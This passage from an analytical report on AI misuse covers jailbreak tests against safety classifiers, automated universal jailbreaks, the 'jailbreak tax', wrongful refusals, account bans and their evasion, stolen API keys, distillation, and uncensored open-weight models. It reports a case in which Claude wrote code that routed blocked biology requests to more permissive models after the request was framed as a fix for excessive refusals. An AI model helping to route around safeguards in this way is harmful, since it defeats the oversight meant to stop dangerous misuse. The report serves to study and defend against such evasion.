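| Single classifier for request and reply | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 28 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
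| Internal check, then classifier (final version) | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is beyond doubt, but the ranking by safety is less certain. If the final version were as weak as the older pair, we would expect an average of 3.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, with a more than 10% chance of seeing one or none. The three newer versions together had 8 in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older pair, which is better evidence that reading request and reply together helps.

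Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. They didn't find one for the version with a small and a large classifier either, but experts outside the bounty did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### Why a high block rate can still mean frequent failure

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger attacks, adapted to each defence, get past published jailbreak defences. Defences that do well on a fixed set of prompts therefore often fail against people who can learn from each refusal.

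Defences fail partly because attackers can try repeatedly. In an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) say that sophisticated attackers using prompt injections, which are inputs designed to get round a model's safeguards, succeed about half the time if they get ten tries. If the tries were independent, a defence that blocks 93% of them would stop all ten about 48% of the time (0.93^10 ≈ 0.48). A developer could truthfully advertise the 93% even though about half of these attackers would succeed. Real attackers should do better on their later tries because they learn from the earlier ones.

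Fixed tests are still useful for comparing defences, because every defence faces the same prompts and thousands of prompts give precise figures. But they only show how well a defence works against the attacks their designers thought to include.

Bounties bring in people who think of other attacks, including ones that exploit weaknesses outside the classifier. During Anthropic's first bounty, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The company then discovered that its software briefly kept sending text after the classifier had triggered a stop. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this bug.

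A bounty that nobody wins is harder to interpret, because the result depends on who took part and what they stood to gain. In the first bounty, participants could collect money once an answer had half the detail of an unprotected model's, so they had little reason to look for a more detailed one. Many of the best reports exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that happened to include the right terms. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the grading, not the classifiers, was the weakest part of the system. They may be right, but participants who could win by fooling the grader had less reason to attack the classifiers, so the bounty tested the classifiers less thoroughly than one would expect from the number of hours.

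### How long an expert needs

No deployed defence has stopped every skilled attacker, so the time an attack takes may be a better measure of a defence than whether the attack succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading AI models, uses this measure in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has examined.

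Experts tested two models released six months apart. On one, an expert needed only 10 minutes to find and use a publicly known weakness that unlocked help with biological weapons. On the other, experts had to develop a new jailbreak, which took over 7 hours. The institute estimates that this was about 40 times as long, and expects a novice to need far longer.

Protection against biological misuse is unusually strong, however. In the December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that jailbreaks in the institute's tests took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies also said that the latest models from some companies took around 30 minutes to jailbreak, while those from others took around 5 hours. The institute found almost no link between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack, and it attributes the differences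 mostly to how much work companies put into their safeguards.

In the latest test, on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, the institute's experts took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked. The six hours for hacking and the seven for biology are not directly comparable, so they don't show whether safeguards have improved or got worse since 2025.

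Seven hours of expert work is a real obstacle for someone working alone, but not for people who copy the finished jailbreak. Automation could also make expert hours a misleading measure of difficulty, because once someone has built an automated tool, the next jailbreak may take mostly computer time. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

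An automated search presumably has to send many prompts that the classifiers block before it finds one that gets through. A provider that watches accounts over time could notice the blocked prompts and ban the user, so account bans may matter more against automated attacks than against a careful person who sends only a few prompts.

### How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

A successful jailbreak can also leave the misuser with worse answers, because an elaborate disguise may distract or confuse the model. Researchers call this the jailbreak tax. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of hard science questions using two complex jailbreaks. Its accuracy dropped from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other.

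More capable models lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions that mostly cover biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced attackers who had worked on real safeguards. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% when it had the most time to reason.

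One reason is that weaker models often fail to decode a disguised question, while stronger ones can decode it and still have enough ability left to answer. Even with a jailbreak, Opus 4.6 did better on all five sets than Sonnet 4.5 did without one. Someone who jailbreaks the newest model to misuse it can therefore get better help than an honest user of a slightly older one.

Zhu and colleagues ran the strongest attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, against the classifiers Anthropic was using at the time. On three protected models, 92–100% of harmful biology requests got through, and the models lost less than 5% of their accuracy. The test used only 25 such requests, so the exact rates are uncertain, but hundreds of hours of human effort against similar classifiers had produced no comparable result.

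The other jailbreaks were much less useful. Most almost never got past the classifiers. Some elaborate ones got past about half the time or more, but they lowered the model's accuracy by roughly a third. Someone without the automated tool therefore still has to choose between being blocked and getting worse answers.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers no longer count on the jailbreak tax when they argue that a model is safe. This is sensible, though their results probably understate the tax for an ordinary misuser, because they tried ten phrasings of each question and reported the best, and a novice wouldn't know which one that was. The tax was also larger for questions that required more reasoning. In a preliminary test of Opus 4.6 on a longer agentic task, several jailbreaks cut its performance by an average of 40%.

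Small losses in accuracy can add up over a long project. Suppose a project has ten steps, and an unrestricted model gets each one right 90% of the time. The chance that all ten are right is about 35%. If a jailbreak lowers the model's accuracy by 7.7%, each step succeeds 83% of the time and the chance falls to about 16%. A loss of 33.1% would reduce it to 0.6%. This assumes that the person misusing the model can't spot a mistake and ask again, which is more realistic for a novice than for an expert.

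With the best models, a user who switches to another jailbreak now gets nearly the same help, and so counts almost fully toward r in the formula for the remaining harm share. Patching one jailbreak therefore does little good if users switch to another, unless the second is hard to find. Some misusers will switch to another model instead.

### What wrongful refusals cost

Any filter can block more attacks if it also blocks more harmless requests. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *DoubtProbe* that developers who rely on known attacks face this trade-off repeatedly, because new jailbreaks differ from the ones in the training data and developers widen the filter to catch them. Their defence checks whether important parts of a request get lost when software reduces it to an outline and rebuilds it. On one standard set of attacks, it cut the success rate from 29.3% to 10.0%, and it blocked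 about 2% of the harmless requests in two other sets.

At the scale providers operate, a filter that wrongly blocks 2% of harmless conversations affects many users. Suppose a service has 10 million conversations a day, 100 of them dangerous. The filter would block about 200,000 harmless ones. Anthropic's final version refused 0.05% of traffic, which would be 5,000 conversations. Even if it caught 95 of the 100 dangerous ones, about 98% of the conversations it blocked would be harmless.

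Whether 5,000 interrupted conversations a day are acceptable depends on what the refusals prevent. Most people would accept them to make a biological attack less likely, especially if users can rephrase a question and carry on, but they would be hard to justify for preventing rude jokes. Banning users after one blocked conversation would be much harsher. Nearly all of those banned would have done nothing wrong, so providers have good reason to wait for repeated violations.

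Sharma and colleagues also found that extra refusals were more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so chemists and their students face a higher rate than the average. Refusals also increase when the defence covers more topics. When they applied their improved method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, it refused about 1.74% of traffic, whereas the version for chemical weapons alone had added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate.

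The successor refuses far less while covering the same four kinds of weapon, so better engineering can reduce both kinds of error at once. This may be harder to repeat for hacking, which shares many skills with ordinary programming. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that misuse is easier to block when the knowledge has few harmless uses.

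## What AI companies report after banning accounts and tightening safeguards

AI companies sometimes see in their own data what people do after a ban or a refusal. Tests of safeguards don't capture this, since they measure how long people need to get past the safeguards. The fullest account is Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud and weapons development.

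Anthropic describes these cases as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical misuse. Most involve determined people, since someone who stops after one ban gives the company little to report. The reports are therefore good evidence of how persistent misusers behave, but very weak evidence of how many there are.

### Groups that came back

The largest cases of users returning after a ban involve distillation, training a weaker AI model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies often do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from doing it with Claude. Anthropic also doesn't offer Claude in China, so Chinese AI companies that want to use it go through proxy services, which resell access from thousands of accounts opened under false identities.

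According to Anthropic, operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used two main pools of such accounts to copy Claude's abilities into Alibaba's Qwen models. When Anthropic banned the first pool, of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to the second. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. At its peak, the Alibaba operation sent Claude nearly 3 million requests a day from over 3,500 accounts. Anthropic gives no traffic figures for the days around the ban, so it's unclear whether losing the first pool slowed the operation.

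In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its reply) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. All three companies appear again in the September report.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
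| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total given |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million from May to July |

The higher figures could partly reflect better detection, and the February figures have no dates, so the growth is hard to measure. Anthropic also competes with these companies and made the attributions itself. However, CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* mentions a joint advisory in which three US agencies, including the FBI, also accused Chinese AI companies of systematically distilling American models. If Anthropic's attributions are right, bans and public exposure in February kept these companies away for a few months at most.

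OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 30, 2026) describes an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning of the company's models, which had begun by early July. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that over 15,000 accounts were involved.

A company copying a model through distillation needs millions of answers, many of them to harmless programming questions, and it can pay to replace banned accounts in bulk. A person seeking forbidden help, such as with a piece of malware, may need one account for an evening. The company is therefore probably much more likely to return after a ban. It is also easier to recognise when it does, because thousands of accounts sending similar requests stand out, while an individual who returns and sends a handful of requests may never be linked to the earlier account.

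One case in the September report is closer to ordinary misuse. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of biologists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic, and told the other AI companies affected. The operator returned within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's users continued to reach Claude through other companies that had access.

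Smaller operations come back too. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) lists STORM-2035 as a "recidivist" influence operation, meaning a covert attempt to sway public opinion, often through fake accounts or news sites. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts, one after another, to produce fake political news. Anthropic banned the accounts and built a detector for the operation's behavior because it expects the person to try again. In August 2026, OpenAI banned the accounts of scammers in the Cambodian city of Poipet and also blocked new registrations to try to prevent their return, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

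None of these reports gives the share of banned users who return, which a provider would need to estimate r in the formula for the remaining harm share. A provider could get a minimum for this share by choosing a group of banned operations in advance and reporting how many it saw again within, say, 90 days. The true share would be higher because the provider would miss people who changed their behaviour, as Wikipedia's moderators miss skilful ban evaders.

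### Moving to a less protected model

The clearest case of displacement between models involves Zhipu, a Chinese company known abroad as Z.ai. Before releasing a new model, Zhipu tried to collect answers to hacking problems from Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model. Fable's safeguards against hacking degraded the results until Zhipu gave up. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and to another American company's leading model. According to Anthropic, they chose those models expressly because they judged their safeguards to be weaker.

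Anthropic doesn't explain how it learned their reasons, and it has an obvious interest in showing that Fable is better protected than a rival's model. But its account isn't entirely flattering, since one of the two substitutes was Anthropic's own Opus 4.6. Zhipu collected solutions mainly from the rival's model and used Opus 4.6 mostly to grade them. Fable's safeguards worked, but Zhipu still got help with its project, even though the problem would have seemed to disappear to anyone who looked only at Fable's data.

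A provider that tightens safeguards only on its newest model thus leaves its older models available as substitutes. This can be reasonable if the older models are too weak to do much harm. Anthropic makes this argument about a researcher outside the United States who was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Its classifiers blocked this kind of work on the stronger models, so the researcher spent several weeks using two of Anthropic's weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that they provided mainly clerical help with study design and data analysis. In the formula, this corresponds to a small h, the harm of each act after the move.

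The estimate is plausible, but it comes from the company that supplied the help. The gap between old and new models also doesn't protect anyone for long. Opus 4.6 was among the most capable models in the jailbreak experiments of early 2026, and a few months later people who couldn't get what they wanted from Fable were using it instead.

Before the ban, the biology platform's developer had built a system that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. After the ban, the developer extended it to send biology requests to more permissive models from the start, and added a test that failed if a request Claude would normally reject reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, because the developer presented the task as a fix for excessive refusals. With such a system, Anthropic would record fewer dangerous requests even if the platform's users sent as many as before. A drop in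 blocked requests is therefore poor evidence that safeguards are discouraging misuse.

Apart from Zhipu's attempts, none of the misuse cases in the September report involved Fable or the more restricted Mythos models. Strong safeguards may well be one reason. But people also had less opportunity to misuse these models, because Fable was new in the summer of 2026 and unavailable for part of June, and the public never had access to Mythos.

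People don't always choose the model with the fewest restrictions. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups, probably based in China, that used ChatGPT to write posts attacking American technology policy. They had to disguise their location to use it, although Chinese models were available to them. OpenAI can't tell why they chose ChatGPT. Quality or habit could explain it, or they may have used several models and OpenAI saw only the work they did with ChatGPT.

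### A plan that went ahead after a refusal

Providers rarely learn what happens after a model refuses, but OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes one case in which OpenAI did. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

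The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT after the refusal. OpenAI's investigators found a hashtag from the progress report on several websites, alongside cartoons that did not seem to come from OpenAI's models. The campaign achieved very little. No video that OpenAI found had more than four views, and most posts on X attracted no response. The user reported that social platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

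OpenAI learned this because the user still had an account after the refusal. If it had banned the user in October, it would probably never have seen the progress report. Intelligence services face the same choice when they decide whether to arrest a suspect or keep watching. Watching is easier to justify for a feeble smear campaign than for an attempt to make a weapon, because every further answer could help the user make it.

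Even an account that stays open may reveal only part of an operation. In October 2026, OpenAI banned a group of Russian users who ran a fake research centre in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use its models to make campaign material. Losing ChatGPT would have slowed their internal reporting but may have had little effect on the campaign.

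Other operators split the work among several companies' models. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played thousands of invented people and chatted with at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. Other companies' models suggested replies for hired workers and edited the profile pictures. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a likely Russian operation that had returned to ChatGPT and used it to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. People who already use several models can replace one more easily than people who have to find a substitute from scratch.

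### Harm that continues after a ban

A ban can also come too late to stop the harm, even if the user never returns. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system for the country's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. Anthropic banned the consultant, which stopped further development with Claude. The ban did not stop the surveillance, because the finished system runs on the government's own computers, using models installed there.

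Similarly, Anthropic banned a group in Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. By then the group had built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude. The formula for the remaining harm share doesn't capture such cases well, because it counts only harm from what people do after a block. Unlike a banned troll's old posts, which lose readers over time, software can remain just as useful after its author loses the account.

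Early detection is much more valuable for some kinds of misuse than for others. Each day of a ban hinders a scammer who needs new messages daily, but banning someone who is building a tool matters only if it happens before the tool works.

In other cases, there was little harm to prevent. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, most of which attracted hardly any readers. Anthropic notes that it often catches influence operations during setup, so some might have found an audience later.

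### Stolen keys and resold access

People sometimes misuse a model through an innocent customer's account. Businesses that build Claude into their own software have an API key, a secret code Anthropic uses to identify and bill them. A thief who gets the key can use Claude at the customer's expense, and the requests appear to come from the customer. Anthropic says that in all the cases it describes, the thieves took keys from its customers and did not break into its own systems.

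Three cases involved stolen AI keys. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a collective known for data theft and extortion, stole keys from companies they had hacked. They used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. A Russian-speaking criminal stole keys for several providers' models from an AI company and switched to them from their own. The same person later attacked about 30 AI companies in four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never reached it. A French-speaking hacktivist (a politically motivated hacker) ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist targeted 42 organizations, including political parties and news outlets, and got into at least 14.

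Banning an account whose key was stolen would punish the victim and perhaps cut off everyone who uses the victim's product. The provider can instead cancel the key and let the customer create a new one, but this stops the thief only until they use another stolen key. The hacktivist had several and rotated between them so that the misuse blended in with the owners' normal traffic. These thefts also weaken the case for identity checks at sign-up, because the thief uses an account whose owner has already passed the check.

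Many stolen keys end up with resellers. Anthropic found one reseller account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer used it to write a complete grant application in about an hour, for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The account's operator logged in through the same connections as a group of fraudulent accounts Anthropic had already banned, so the bans had evidently not shut down this supply network.

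Banned users who buy resold access may get a different model from the one they paid for and have their own accounts stolen. A group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to another model. It also stole customers' Anthropic login details and sold them to other resellers. If such fraud makes buyers distrust resellers, it may help providers keep some banned users out, much as the Dutch police hoped to undermine trust in drug markets by secretly running one.

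In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people over a scheme that used stolen customer keys to enter its Azure OpenAI service and resell the access. Two months later it named four of them, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Unlike an account ban, a lawsuit still applies to a person who switches to new keys. But it takes months and works best against people in places where the courts will cooperate. Research on websites that sell denial-of-service attacks suggests that stopped sellers may also be replaced, since new ones soon appeared after police removed the old ones.

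### From banning accounts to identifying organizations

Anthropic compares the proxy networks to a hydra because a new account replaces each one it bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Phone checks for the 5,000 accounts in Alibaba's first pool would have cost about $1,300 at the average American price, a negligible amount for a company of that size.

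Anthropic therefore now tries to identify the organization behind proxy accounts and act against everything that organization runs, instead of relying on banning the accounts one by one. In the February cases, its investigators compared internet addresses, payment methods and the timing of requests across accounts. Some details matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. Once investigators know an organization's patterns, they can look for them in accounts that appear unrelated, including new ones.

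Removing all of a company's Claude accounts is only loosely comparable to Facebook's removal of several hundred accounts of a hate organization at once, which left nobody to help returning members find each other. A company like Alibaba has offices and managers, so its staff don't need Claude to stay in touch. Removing its accounts interrupts its access to Claude's answers but leaves the organization intact.

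Acting against a whole organization also requires patience, because banning the first pool of accounts as soon as it is found alerts the operators, who move to the second. But the operation continues while investigators look for the second pool. At Alibaba's peak rate, a week's delay would allow up to 21 million more exchanges. Waiting makes sense if the second pool would otherwise survive for much longer than a week, but much less sense when a few answers could do serious damage.

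In addition to identification, Anthropic blocks requests that look like distillation, requires some suspicious users to prove their identity, and has Claude summarise its reasoning so that copied transcripts are less useful for training. Summarising the reasoning makes each account less valuable to an operator, so it still works when the operator has thousands of accounts in reserve.

### Sharing findings between companies

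AI companies have started to warn each other about people they ban. OpenAI told Anthropic about people who had returned to its platform after a ban, and the tip led Anthropic to someone in Kenya who was using Claude to write political tweets in batches of 50, meant to look like the spontaneous opinions of ordinary Kenyans. Anthropic banned the account and built a detector for similar behaviour. It also told other companies about the dating apps, because the apps also relied on those companies' models. In Anthropic's February cases, some partners had seen the same groups on their own platforms, which helped confirm who was responsible.

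These exchanges mostly cover who is misusing a model and what their accounts look like, which helps another company find the same people. They would not have solved the problem that Zhipu exposed, because a company that receives a list of suspicious accounts can still have weaker safeguards than the company that sent it, and Zhipu could have used new accounts there.

The biology platform's quick return shows that sharing information may achieve little against a persistent operator. Anthropic doesn't say what the companies it warned did with the information. To find out whether sharing works, two or more providers would have to publish what happened to the same operation on each of their services after a joint ban. None of the reports includes this, so the prediction that fewer people will move to another service when providers act together remains almost untested for AI.

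### Why riskier hackers don't prove that bans backfire

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), published on Anthropic's research site, is the closest thing to a large statistical study. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much damage the activity did or could have done.

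The share of the accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. People also used Claude more for work inside networks they had already broken into, such as finding other users' accounts, and less for preparation, such as writing malware.

The study wasn't designed to test whether bans make people behave worse, though its results could look like evidence that they do. It records what each account did before its ban and doesn't follow anyone afterwards. The accounts in the two halves of the year are different. If some banned hackers came back under new names and behaved worse, they would appear in the data twice, with nothing to connect the two entries.

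Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. AI models also became much more capable during the year. Because the score includes how much the model contributed, a hacker with the same skills and intentions could score higher by using a better model.

The share can also rise because low-risk users leave. Suppose 100 hackers misuse a service and 33 of them are medium risk or higher. If 41 of the low-risk hackers give up and nobody else changes, 33 of the remaining 59, or 56%, are medium risk or higher. The remaining hackers look much more dangerous as a group, although the total harm has fallen. Guru and colleagues believe that the number of people using AI for hacking is growing, so departures are unlikely to explain the whole increase.

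According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the 832 accounts are only a subset of those it banned for hacking, chosen because investigators had enough detail to analyse them. If different kinds of accounts began to leave detailed records, the results would change even with no change in how hackers in general behaved.

The study's more reliable finding is that the number of hacking techniques someone asked about was a weak guide to the risk they posed. A state-sponsored group that used Claude to break into government systems in 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many techniques as the group's 30. Unlike those accounts, the group had Claude carry out much of the operation on its own. A provider that bans the users who trigger the most alarms could therefore remove many amateurs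 and miss the people who do the most damage.

### Bans that hit the wrong people

Misuse reports are poor evidence about wrongful bans because companies publish the cases they are confident about, but some of the people in them may have done nothing dangerous. Anthropic says the biologists in its September report are working scientists and does not claim they intended harm. One was cataloguing animal venoms with the stated aim of finding painkillers and antidepressants, though the same work could help someone design a paralysing toxin. Anthropic's classifier had let most of this work through, and the company banned the account for using Claude from an unsupported region.

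Such cases carry both real risks and real benefits, and the text of a request often doesn't show which are greater. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only through programmes for vetted users. It has a similar arrangement for security professionals, whose legitimate work can look like an attack. Vetting lets those who qualify use these abilities, but a student or an independent researcher without a recognised employer may find it hard to qualify.

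Acting against whole organizations makes mistakes of this kind more likely. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. A ban on everyone at those institutions would mainly affect people doing harmless work. Anthropic also linked nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were building software for attack drones. Eight of the nine had done only ordinary freelance jobs, but Anthropic banned them too, because its policy in weapons cases was to ban every account it could connect to the group. That may be justified, since the group could otherwise have continued from one of those eight.

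The only broad figure on mistaken bans comes from appeals. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, equal to about 0.4% of the 11.4 million it imposed. The error rate for real people could be much higher, because automated accounts don't appeal and some wrongly banned users don't either. If only 1 million of the bans had affected real people, for example, the reversals would be 4.2% of those bans.

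## Open-weight models as a destination for misuse

A banned user who can't get past an identity check, or doesn't want to keep buying accounts, can download an open-weight model and run it where no company sees the requests. Most developers train such models to refuse harmful requests, but other people remove the refusals and share the uncensored versions. How far this weakens bans and patches depends on whether a suitable uncensored model exists, how well it does what the user wants, and how many blocked users switch. There is good evidence that the models exist, reasonable evidence about their quality, and very little about who switches.

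### How many uncensored models there are

The most detailed count comes from Garcia, May and colleagues (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. The researchers, from the AI security company 10a Labs, searched the model-sharing site Hugging Face for 55 terms associated with uncensored models, some in Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific producers had published. They found 17,727 entries dating from January 2024 to early March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted the entries and rejected 30% as irrelevant.

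Of the 12,360 that remained, 3,471 were original uncensored models and 8,164 were compressed copies. Most of the rest were blends of several models. Compression stores a model's parameters less precisely so that the model can fit on an ordinary computer, such as a laptop. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual precision and about 4 after heavy compression.

These numbers are approximate. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, the researchers counted entries on the site rather than distinct models, and they didn't cover other sites or private collections.

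The supply of open-weight models with refusals removed has grown quickly because the removal has become easy. Until late 2025, removing refusals required a working knowledge of a model's internals. Then a free tool called Heretic reduced the job to a single command, and the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

Garcia and colleagues also looked for software built on uncensored models and found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They classed 411 of these (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. The malicious group includes tools for hacking, fraud and writing malware, but also any that produce "content that specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include some programs for writing sexual fiction. The 25% is a share of programs and doesn't measure how much people use them. GitHub users give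 stars to projects they like, and the 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, or about seven each, so many are probably hobby projects that few people have tried.

New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, before Heretic existed and around the time that Ollama, a program that makes models easy to download and run, became well established. Developers seem to have responded more to convenience than to the number of models available.

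### Why removing a model rarely gets rid of it

The originals in the count had an average of 2.4 compressed copies each, usually made by someone other than the original's producer. If Hugging Face deletes an original, the copies stay up under other accounts and on other sites, and anyone who has saved the files can upload them again. Popular models tend to have more copies, which makes them harder to remove. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while everyone else's had about two each.

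Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, and the largest takes requests from the public. Garcia and colleagues say that acting against a few such accounts would affect far more copies than acting against the same number of producers. That is probably true in the short run, but over 1,000 accounts redistribute these models and much of the work is automated, so others could take over. One of the three accounts, Triangle104, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies. Garcia and colleagues say that other copies of those models survive elsewhere, but not how many they traced.

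A platform can remove one model and leave similar ones available. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3, a model from Zhipu (Z.ai), that its uploader had advertised as altered "for offensive cyber". *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article on the news site Transformer, reports that the same uploader still offered an unrestricted version of the newer Kimi K3.1 and another GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. The uploader claims that GLM-5.3 version refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Models that other people advertised for hacking also stayed up. In July, Hugging Face had hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed.

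Hugging Face did not explain why it removed that model. Its policy forbids models designed to gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code, and a model that answers every question isn't necessarily designed for either. If the advertising was the reason for the removal, an uploader can avoid removal by choosing a blander name.

Hosting rules could still matter for casual misusers. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert quoted by Stokel-Walker, accepts that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but he sees this as different from offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed.

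### How good the substitutes are

The best open-weight models are a few months behind closed models in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each major open model's score on a common index and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

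When Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4, the gap was 64 days. It had grown by 29 days only because no better open model had come out in that time. A user who loses access to a closed model just after a major open release therefore gives up less than a user who loses it just before.

The gap is wider in hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026), a comparison by the research group Epoch AI, ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet public at the time. When the UK AI Security Institute later tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on simulated computer networks, the model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three of them, and neither got through the hardest one. The institute's post on the results, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos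 5* (2026), says the gap has broadly held since July, when the institute estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

Less than five months after the US government put Mythos 5 under export controls, anyone could download a model with similar results on these tests.

The largest open-weight models are easier to download than to run. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) places Kimi K3.1 Pro in the 3-trillion-parameter class. Even after heavy compression, a model of that size needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the danger from the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced groups. By contrast, 41% of the entries that Garcia and colleagues counted had between 3 and 8 billion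 parameters. The three-month lag therefore mostly applies to different models from the thousands of uncensored ones, and someone with only a laptop is much more than three months behind.

Users who can't run a large model themselves can use one hosted by someone else. At least one company sells online access to uncensored models, in one case for 20 cents per million input tokens (word fragments). Its customers still depend on a provider that can close their accounts, so a hosted model is less of a refuge than one on the user's own machine.

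How much the gap between open and closed models matters depends on the task. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that both can do jobs that would take a person less than eight hours, and that open models become able to do longer jobs about four months after closed models do. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, but tests of harmful requests support the same conclusion. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the fairly weak models it tested scored over 80% on the chemical, biological and cybercrime questions in a widely used safety test. A person who wants help at that level loses almost nothing by switching from a closed model to an open one.

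Open models can also do some demanding work. In an Epoch AI experiment, GLM-5.3 used security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to develop working attacks on six Firefox releases. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that each attack cost roughly $1,000. That price would deter a casual attacker but not a criminal group.

### Whether blocked users switch

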